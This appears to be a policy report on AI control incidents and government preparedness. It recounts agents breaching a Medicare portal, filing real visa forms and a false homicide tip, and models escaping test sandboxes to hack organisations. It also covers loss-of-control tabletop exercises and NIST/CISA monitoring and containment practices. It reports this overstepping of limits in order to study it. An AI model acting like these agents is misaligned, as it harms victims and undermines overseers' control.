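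Auditors had also judged the agency's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective" in 2024, and thought it poorly placed to keep services running after a major breach, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Figures from the national audit office, ANAO, show that 82% of the central government bodies it covered said they had an incident response plan, but counting plans may overstate readiness.

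The breach has led to a large policy response. Within a week of the announcement, the government told departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations from PM&C's review of the response, including options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that Services Australia was among the agencies that helped run the review, so the breached agency took part in assessing the response.

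Most of the larger changes are still promises. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", and the government intends to legislate in 2027. The recommendation on mandatory reporting is only that the government "consider" it, although the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) makes it sound settled.

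### Visa forms and a false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites in unintended ways during tests and internal work. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms and reached restricted data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

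Claude submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when the problem came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that Claude submitted them after practice versions of the website failed to load.

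In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields blank. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) adds that the tip was marked as spam. The police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip.

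Anthropic described the real-world impact of these cases as minimal and considered them much less severe than break-ins it had reported over the summer. That assessment of the harm fits what outsiders have reported, but it doesn't address the police's objection that for two months they had no reason to check whether a detective had acted on an invented witness.

Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the visa applications became the first case for the government's new AI task force, whose leaders warned companies against delayed notification. The federal government had no playbook for such a case at the time. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and NSA released their voluntary incident response practices later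 that month.

The immediate changes came from Anthropic, which suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a monitor for models that aggressively probe a test, try to escape it, or unexpectedly gain internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the agents from submitting the visa forms if they already had permission to use the internet, because submitting a form looks much like ordinary work.

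### The PHP emergency

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*. The flaws, which the press named PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on somebody else's server.

Researchers usually keep a flaw like PHP2Shell secret until a fix is ready. Word of this one leaked, and the first attack attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Several security companies recorded attempts before the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).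 The PHP project released its patches on 21 October, and operators around the world hurried to install them (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*).

CISA waited for evidence of successful attacks before it used one of its strongest powers. By 27 October it had confirmed such attacks on two PHP flaws (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*), and it gave federal agencies until that Thursday to deal with them (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). CISA already keeps a list of flaws that attackers are using and sets deadlines for agencies to fix them. This process applied directly to the PHP flaws, even though AI had helped find them.

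According to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), a small team of PHP maintainers had known about one unfixed bug for two years. A neglected bug is less risky when few people have the skill and patience to find it. AI auditing removes much of that protection, so an old backlog of unfixed bugs can become an emergency within days.

### Where the time went

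The table below compares the delays. It includes a case from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to someone else's system during a security test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports this and three similar cases. Most dates in the table come from the companies or the tabled Australian documents. The timing of the police tip comes from Fortune, and the attack dates for PHP come from Arghire.

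| Case | Event | Detection | Notification of those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days of detection | 13 November 2025 |
| Misconfigured security test | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
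| Philadelphia police tip | July 2026 | Within about two months | About two months after the tip | 9 October 2026 |
| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | By 9 October 2026 | By 9 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
| PHP flaws | First attack attempts on 17 October 2026 | Before 21 October 2026 | 21 October 2026, with the patches | Before 21 October 2026, through leaks |

Notification was not always the slowest step, though officials have complained about it most. In the January case, Anthropic took about seven months to discover the incident and then at most several weeks to report it.

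In the Medicare case, it is less clear whether detection or notification took longer. The prime minister's office learnt of the breach 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, at least 29 more before it sent the notification email, and another nine inside the Australian government. The 54- and 29-day figures are uncertain because OpenAI had documented the breach "by" 12 August and may have found it earlier. If its staff knew before the end of July, OpenAI took longer to send the email than to detect the breach.

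A reporting deadline would therefore shorten only part of the delay. If Australia had required companies to report within three days of detection, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August instead of 10 September, but that would still have been eight weeks after the breach. A much earlier warning would have required OpenAI to notice the agent's behaviour as it happened.

Those 29 days also mattered because anyone else who found the hole in the server could have used it while OpenAI knew about it and Services Australia did not. A public warning also informs attackers, as the PHP case shows, so a company might hesitate to give one. That is a poor reason to delay privately telling the server's owner, who is the only party able to close the hole.

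### Who noticed first

Companies discovered the espionage campaign and, as far as public accounts show, all the control incidents in the table. The PHP warnings also came from outside government, through researchers and security companies. A British case suggests an explanation for this pattern other than companies simply being better at detection than governments.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber-security test of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI noticed and published a report on 4 August, at most five weeks later, which was faster than in most of the cases in the table. It had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its standard practice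 at the time, but has since stopped doing so.

The institute could find the problem because it was running the agent and had the transcripts. In the other control incidents, the operator was a company. An operator can read the agent's task and what it did next, while a victim sees a few odd requests to a server or an incomplete form. For example, the police had the Philadelphia tip in July, but it looked like ordinary spam.

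Even operators find these records hard to search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the January incident. Staff found that set while assembling transcripts requested by METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further incidents of similar severity. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken people about 90 person-years. Detection on this scale depends on AI, and outsiders have to trust both the company and the model that reviewed the transcripts.

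This arrangement also depends on an operator or host who is willing to investigate. Spies will not report their own AI agents, and Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign only because the group used its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have had the transcripts, and governments and victims would have had to recognise the campaign from its traces. No government or victim was the first to do that in any of these cases.

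### Was the harm small by luck or by design?

Security and luck both played a part, in proportions that differed from case to case. In Australia, the first institute the agent tried kept it out. The agent got into its second target, and the consequences were mild partly because it happened to enter a statistics portal, a target nobody at OpenAI had chosen for its low stakes.

Routine review limited the harm from the visa forms. Officials examine applications before issuing visas, and they can easily discard 20 incomplete ones. Reviewing 20,000 complete applications could have delayed real applicants for weeks. The police tip was also weak because it lacked a name and contact details. A more detailed false tip that named a suspect might have wasted an investigator's time or brought suspicion on an innocent person.

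In the espionage campaign, Anthropic's monitoring and account closures were deliberate protections. Claude's mistakes also held the attackers back, but defenders can't count on such mistakes to continue. Its reports sometimes included credentials that did not work or described public information as secret, so people had to check the results.

The PHP case is the hardest to judge because the precautions may have prevented the harm that would have justified them. Irei asks whether the emergency was real or an overreaction. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October attackers had successfully attacked a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but mass exploitation had not appeared. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported attacks on targets in four countries, 24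 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government. So the threat was real, though smaller than many people had feared.

Whether attackers spared most unpatched servers is a partial test of whether patching limited the damage. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, which suggests that plenty of targets remained. Attackers' choices or difficulties, as well as quick defenders, therefore help explain why there were no mass attacks in the first week. But operators had to decide whether to restrict access before anyone knew this, and for most of them a few hours of restricted access would do much less harm than a hijacked server. Jones reports that the security community faced growing scrutiny as the predicted attacks were slow to appear, and repeated alarms may make operators slower to respond to the next warning.

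### Limits of the evidence

The Medicare breach and the visa form incident were over before anybody began to respond. Nobody had to stop an agent that was still moving between systems, or choose between a blackout and leaving an intruder inside a power company. We can therefore learn about discovery and reporting from these cases, but very little about containment. The PHP emergency was still under way when people responded, but human operators could each protect their own systems by installing the same patch.

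The known cases are also a selective sample. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI searched their records and published what they found, but developers that keep poor records or choose not to publish contribute no cases. The published list therefore can't show how often control incidents happen across the industry, and it could make the most open organisations look more careless than the others.

In a severe incident, people would notice stopped pumps or a failing power grid within minutes, so a government would learn that something was wrong much sooner than in the incidents that went undetected for months. Learning the cause might still take that long. Without OpenAI's email, Services Australia might never have found out that an AI agent had entered its portal.

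During an emergency, officials could ask each major developer whether one of its agents was responsible. A company that knew the time and the target could search far faster than OpenAI did when it reviewed billions of runs without a particular victim to look for. None of these incidents tested how long a company would take to answer, or whether officials would believe one that said no.

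## What have crisis exercises found?

None of these incidents forced a cabinet to decide how to respond to AI agents that were still operating. The closest evidence on how senior people would decide comes from exercises, and most of the published ones are tabletops.

### How a table-top exercise works

Organisers write a fictional crisis and give each player a post, such as defence secretary. An expert briefs the group, as staff would in a real emergency, and a facilitator asks what they want to do. The players argue, ask for information that may not exist, and agree on their advice. Then the organisers skip ahead in time, reveal what has happened since, and ask again. Note-takers record where the discussion got stuck.

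Talking through a crisis is a quick way to find gaps. If the energy secretary and the homeland security secretary each expect the other to call the power companies, an hour's conversation will probably expose the misunderstanding. But a discussion can't show how likely the crisis is, whether a shutdown switch works, or how participants would behave after three nights without sleep. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky call for realistic, military-style exercises because agencies that rely on checklists and response plans may not discover their blind spots until an attack.

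Table-top exercises also advance in turns, so the fictional attack stops while the players talk. This weakness matters more for AI-enabled automation than for most threats. Ministers can spend forty minutes debating whether to isolate a data centre, and the AI agents will make no progress in that time. The exercise will show that the ministers disagree, but it will usually understate the harm their disagreement would do in a real attack.

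RAND, a non-profit research organisation, has run many of the published AI exercises. They use its "Day After" format, which RAND researchers first used to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 version about attacks on information systems during a conflict in which Iran fights the United States and its allies. The researchers ran it six times in five months and refined the ideas after each run. Repeating an exercise helps separate one group's quirks from problems that most groups run into.

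### The Robot Insurgency

The most relevant example is a scenario that RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The scenario is part of a series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do every intellectual task at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

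RAND designed the exercise to take ten to sixteen people two hours, with no preparation, so that many different groups could play it. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Except where the scenario differs, players assume that politics, technology and the weaknesses of computer systems are much as they are today.

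In the opening turn, a massive cyber-attack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power utilities. It has killed twenty-six people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

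The next turn is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. This is a loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. The players advise the president again and consider whether their original advice still makes sense.

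### Why the players needed to know whom to blame

In every run, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. The table lists the responses they favoured. The last column gives the likely consequences of a wrong guess, which are inferred from those responses rather than measured by RAND.

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | Likely cost if the suspicion is wrong |
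|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to forestall China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | The United States risks a war over something China did not do, and loses its help |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it | If China did it, the attacker joins the investigation; if AI agents did it, they spread while diplomats negotiate |
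| Uncontrolled AI agents | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks | If China did it, American officials show the attacker where their networks are weak |

A president can't do all of these and wait to see which was right. Chinese leaders who see American forces mobilising near Taiwan are unlikely to agree to a joint shutdown of data centres.

Players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which RAND calls "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These resemble the measures the fictional water utility needed. Some could still do harm, because isolating a data centre that turns out to be healthy would cut off any hospitals and banks that rely on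 it.

When the players didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards aggressive and preventive action, even if it was itself disruptive. But an analysis of other cyber-crisis games, published on the website The Republic of Agora (2025), found that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. One of them said, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action." A real president would probably feel pressure to do both at once.

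### What the players lacked

Smith and colleagues highlight three capabilities that players wanted to have before the crisis.

The players wanted a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system and work out where the agents came from, whether the attack was deliberate or accidental, how dangerous the model was and how to counter it. Nobody was sure what form the team should take. Most people with the right skills work for AI companies, and the government would also need the owners of affected networks to share what they could see. As the Medicare breach showed, the operator may be the only party that has the agent's records.

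Players also wanted infrastructure that could survive the attack, including secure communications. In one run, they pointed out that agents this widespread would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks, so the government might struggle to contact the companies and allies it needed. Every group discussed needing backup systems from which it could restore critical infrastructure.

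Finally, the players wanted a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding compromised machines (including robots), tracking them and shutting them down. They thought the United States had neither worked out such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan would have helped them convene by providing a coordination group and lead agencies, but the fictional utility case showed that convening already works fairly well.

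Players lacked the details they needed to decide what to shut down. In all four runs, they wanted to switch off infected systems but doubted that the government could. To choose what to disconnect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is too general to use for choosing among several thousand water plants. They also didn't know how much their emergency measures would harm the economy and the public, and asked for estimates.

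Smith and colleagues also list five playbooks that the players wanted.

- **Public messaging.** Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted citizens to help, possibly by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.
- **International cooperation.** Every group thought it would need other countries' help, including China's, and that arranging it from scratch would take too long. Players suggested setting up a private channel to Beijing beforehand.
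- **Targeted shutdown.** Officials would need to know how to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure without catastrophic effects on the people who depend on it.
- **Continuing AI research under attack.** In every run, at least some players expected that defenders would need AI of their own, and wanted to be able to develop it quickly during the crisis.
- **Rules of engagement for novel threats.** These would guide how the government acts against an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks and has no known aims.

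Some of these playbooks could conflict. Researchers building defensive AI need large data centres, but a team following the shutdown playbook may want to isolate the same buildings. The choice of weapons raises a similar problem. Players' ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would also disable electronics in a nearby hospital. Which aim comes first is a question of doctrine that writing five separate playbooks won't settle.

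### A state-backed model and its open-weight rival

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran exercises on a slower kind of crisis in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues published the findings in July 2026 in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

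The ministers had to deal with FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model whose developer the government had funded and publicly backed. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyber-attacks. The ministers had no trustworthy way to assess its risks themselves, so they had to rely on what the developer volunteered. Acting against FlowGPT meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company they had promoted as a national asset.

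Even so, the government had leverage. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close criminals' accounts, tighten safeguards for every user at once and hand over records of what the attackers did. A government that funds the developer can press it to do these things. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement to obtain more information.

Then the organisers introduced an open-weight competitor that was just as capable and had few safety constraints. Criminals could now run their own copies, so there were no accounts to close, no company records to request and no way to impose new safeguards. Restrictions on FlowGPT also became less useful, because attackers could switch to the competitor while the restrictions still limited honest customers, including people defending networks.

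Most of the ministers' remaining options dealt with the targets and the criminals instead of the model. They could protect infrastructure, simulate attacks on critical systems to find weaknesses, warn the organisations most at risk, and share intelligence with allies. Nearly all of these measures take longer than calling a developer, so a government would have to start them before the open-weight model appeared.

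The European players also had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. They debated this when they could have been responding, and afterwards asked for escalation thresholds, which are conditions agreed in advance for moving an incident to a higher level of response. The American players had no such trouble, probably because their scenario opened with 26 deaths rather than because of any difference between American and European officials. This suggests that thresholds matter most for harm that builds up gradually.

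### Other exercises

CISA held two AI exercises in 2024, before agents were capable of most of what these scenarios describe. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes how federal agencies, companies and international partners practised sharing information during an incident that involved an AI-enabled system. The exercises produced a playbook for collaboration on AI security incidents. CISA tested a draft at the second exercise with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. This is a more demanding use of a tabletop exercise than asking participants what they want, because they can discover that an instruction doesn't work.

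In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, presented attendees at a conference in Washington with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The scenario also included signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese AGI. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang: "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". Huang also thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that covered every case. His doubt is a reason not to treat the RAND players' wish list as a complete answer, though a plan can be useful without being comprehensive.

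RAND has published other Day After reports. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has built AGI first and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

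On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played a game against an AI agent, set during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. The agent played China and the politicians played the United States. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

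CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes three moves. In the first, the Americans spread their defences, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. When the Americans then protected the main transport hubs, the agent kept attacking ports and also attacked logistics software and IT services. In the last move, it attacked undefended AI systems that forecast demand and route cargo, to corrupt the information American planners relied on. An opponent that adapts like this is an improvement on a fixed script, although the agent could still act only on its turn.

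Governments announced more exercises in late 2026. Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026) reports a Japanese minister's statement in October that the G7's finance ministers and central banks would jointly rehearse for AI-driven attacks on the financial system. The official communiqué mentioned only a discussion of the risks and of how to strengthen collective preparation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that officials had not announced a date. G7 cyber experts had already completed a cross-border coordination exercise for the financial sector in May, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026).

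Armed forces have gone further with hands-on training. In early November, a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia brought AI agents into Crossed Swords, an exercise in offensive cyber operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). More than 250 people from over 40 countries took part, according to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). The exercise should teach operators how agents behave on a network, but it won't prepare a cabinet to decide when to disconnect one.

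*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes how AI companies are also rehearsing for the political aftermath of an AI disaster. Preparing for public anger does not necessarily equip them to help the government stop the companies' AI agents, which is what the players in RAND's exercises needed.

### Where the findings agree

The RAND exercises are the easiest to compare because they share a format.

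| Exercise | What the players' advice depended on | What they wanted beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Who was responsible, and whether more attacks were coming | Rapid analysis of AI systems, resilient infrastructure, a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | Whether claims about AI progress were true, and how much time was left | Government understanding of advanced AI, a framework for working with its developers |
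| Viral Uplift | Whether AI changed the biological threat fundamentally, and whether to restrict models or pursue the people misusing them | Biological surveillance and early warning (the top priority), monitoring of proliferation, more intelligence |
| Germany, Netherlands and France | Whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and how dangerous the model was | Escalation thresholds, independent evaluation of AI, reviews of cyber-defences, regular information from developers |

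In all of these exercises, players had to make technical judgments without information they could trust, such as who owned an agent, whether a company had really built AGI or how much a model helped criminals. In the European exercises and Two Moonshots, much of the available information came from a company with an interest in the answer. Governments could start building technical expertise before they know which crisis they will face, so it is likely to help more than a playbook for any one scenario.

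The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent studies would be, because RAND was involved in every exercise in the table. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends more government AI expertise, stronger infrastructure and further wargames, but it is a RAND publication too. A US Army exercise gives some outside support for the view that the gaps are mostly organisational. According to Breaking Defense (2026), a general told reporters that none of the 19 lessons he had written down was a product to buy.

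### Do designers build in their conclusions?

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt the Robot Insurgency exercise. RAND first invited officials whose offices worked on AI policy, then widened the invitations to other national security agencies and to people recommended by invitees and its own AI experts. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND also deliberately emphasised loss of control. The agents have already spread around the world by the second turn, so when players conclude that an effective response might be nearly impossible, they are more or less repeating the premise.

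The way notes were taken has a similar effect. Note-takers listened for the issues players struggled with, the capabilities they wanted and the playbooks they needed. Two hours of discussion recorded under those headings will almost certainly produce a list of things to buy and documents to write, but not of what a finance ministry should give up in exchange.

RAND acknowledges much of this. Smith and colleagues describe AGI as hypothetical and say it is unclear how a loss of control might happen. They use games to explore the structure of a problem that nobody yet understands, and their three research questions cover what players tried to find out, what capabilities they wanted and which playbooks they needed. They call the report an initial view and the list of capabilities incomplete, and they leave judgements about the best policies until they have enough runs to identify trends. It would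 therefore be wrong to criticise the exercise as a failed forecast or to cite it as evidence that such an attack is likely.

RAND set the scenario in late 2025 or early 2026, and no such attack occurred. Part of the premise has since become more realistic. According to CSIS, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models in a cyber-security test had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a popular platform for AI developers, to complete their task. But breaking into one company is still far short of running factories on several continents.

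Some of the findings don't depend on the premise. The conflict between responses to China, terrorists and AI agents arose before the players knew that any agents had spread, and it would arise in any attack with several plausible culprits. Findings about what the government doesn't know depend more on who played. A junior analyst might not know which water plants are most exposed even if the Department of Homeland Security has a list. The run with eleven current or former officials and no analysts is therefore the most informative about these gaps. RAND reports that players in all four runs, including this one, faced the attribution problem and doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. But RAND combined the results, so readers can't tell whether the officials were more confident than the analysts.

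A game's rules can also predetermine its findings. CSIS describes each of the agent's attacks as a response to the Americans' defences. Suppose both sides in such a game have 30 tokens and the attacker can see the defender's choices. If the defender puts three tokens on each of the ten targets, the attacker needs six to win one and can win five. If the defender puts six on each of five targets, the attacker can win the five empty ones with three tokens each and use nine of the remaining 15 to take a defended one. Under those rules, any attacker would find the gaps with simple arithmetic, without training in Chinese doctrine, so the agent's success is less interesting than its choice of targets. CSIS concludes that its agent mimicked Beijing effectively, but the game included no real decisions by Beijing for comparison.

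Designers can reduce the problem by stating what an exercise can't answer, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience* does for its own table-top exercise. They can also run exercises that might prove them wrong. RAND plans to repeat the Robot Insurgency, possibly giving players rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure, and may ask players in future exercises to criticise playbooks written in advance. If players who learn the culprit's identity within an hour still can't agree on what to do, slow attribution was not their main obstacle.

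Future exercises could usefully give one group the existing cyber plan and another a new AI plan, then compare how long each takes to reach a workable decision. After the outages of November 2026, officials also need practice in standing down, so some runs should end with the discovery that a faulty software update caused everything.

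## What do the playbooks written for AI incidents say?

Players in the Robot Insurgency asked for playbooks, and American agencies have published several documents on AI incidents since January 2025. Most advise companies, so they would have been of limited use to people playing a president's advisers.

### Sharing information about attacks on AI systems

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, after practising with a draft in 2024. The playbook is for companies that develop, supply or use AI, especially members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry and other governments, and participation is voluntary.

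The playbook's main practical content is its checklists. CISA asks what happened, how the company noticed, which AI systems are affected, what technical traces the attacker left and what the company has done so far. The company also marks how widely CISA may share the information, using a colour code already common among cyber-security teams.

Suppose a hospital chain discovers that someone has tampered with the training data for its triage software, which now ranks some heart attacks as minor. The chain fills in the checklist and sends it to CISA, whose analysts compare it with other reports and warn other hospitals without naming the chain. If several hospitals have the same problem, CISA can bring them together with the software's supplier and the FBI to agree on a response. The playbook suits a case like this well, provided that someone at the chain thinks to report it to CISA.

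It suits most of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 less well, because CISA defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers an AI system, another system that the AI runs or created, or the information on either. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, calls this "AI under attack" and contrasts it with "AI-induced" incidents, in which somebody misuses an AI system or the system malfunctions. The espionage campaign that used Claude was misuse, and the Medicare breach was a malfunction. In both cases the AI was the intruder and the victims' computers were mostly ordinary ones. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) adds the example of AI that helps a fraudster write more convincing messages. A company could still report any of these to CISA as an ordinary cyber incident, but the checklist it would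 use was designed for attacks on AI systems.

The playbook also covers only cooperation. CISA can circulate a warning and convene a call, but the playbook gives nobody the authority to order a model taken offline, and it doesn't help officials choose between shutting down a service and keeping it running with an intruder inside.

### What became of the AI Action Plan?

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, recommends more than 90 federal actions and names NIST in over 25 of them, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). A short part of the plan aims to add AI to "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" in government and industry (quoted in Raunak and Cihon). The White House therefore chose to extend the plans that responders already use, as defenders of all-hazards planning would advise, instead of commissioning a separate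 AI emergency plan.

The plan first called for NIST to work with industry so that response teams' standards, frameworks and equipment take account of AI, including the "fly-away kits" of portable tools that a team carries to a victim's site. Second, CISA was to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow for cyber incidents and software flaws, so that an agency's security chief would consult its chief AI officer. Third, defence, homeland security and intelligence officials were to encourage people to share information about flaws in AI systems.

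NIST has done part of its job. In May 2026, ten months after the plan came out, it held a workshop to find gaps in existing guidance. In their workshop slides, subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space", Raunak and Cihon asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from other incidents. They proposed two streams of work, one on attacks against AI and one on misuse and malfunction. The October 2026 practices on control incidents cover much of what the second stream would need for malfunctions, but they exclude deliberate misuse.

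The first stream is further behind. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a report on the workshop, describes updating the institute's general guide to cyber incidents (SP 800-61) as future work. Its list of next steps doesn't mention fly-away kits. It is unclear whether CISA has revised the federal playbooks. The action on sharing information is hard to check because officials could satisfy an instruction to "encourage" sharing by giving a speech.

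### Ten practices for AI agents that exceed their limits

In the summer before the October guidance, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. Johnson calls the October guidance the government's most detailed cyber-security guidance for test environments.

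*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) says it applies especially to models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal fits that description.

The ten practices fall under the five stages of an incident.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
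| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

**Prepare.** The technical controls mostly limit what an agent can reach. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to give each agent only the access its task requires, explain the limits to it clearly, and assume that it will often find and exploit any mistake in the set-up. They also advise companies to write down their responses to particular scenarios and have software enforce them. For example, if an agent contacts an address outside its approved list, the software might cut its connection and call the duty engineer. People choose the response in advance so that they don't have to deliberate while the agent is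 still running.

To prepare their staff, companies should set criteria for recognising an incident and a way to score its severity. The agencies mention two factors: what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. An incident can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose two companies score each factor from 1 to 5. The Medicare breach might get 4 for the action, because the agent exploited a flaw in a foreign government's server, and 1 for the impact. The 20 visa applications might get 2 on both factors. A company that multiplies the scores would rate the two cases equally serious, at 4 each, while one that uses the higher score would rate the breach 4 and the visa applications 2. Both methods are defensible, but a government that receives reports from both companies couldn't compare their ratings.

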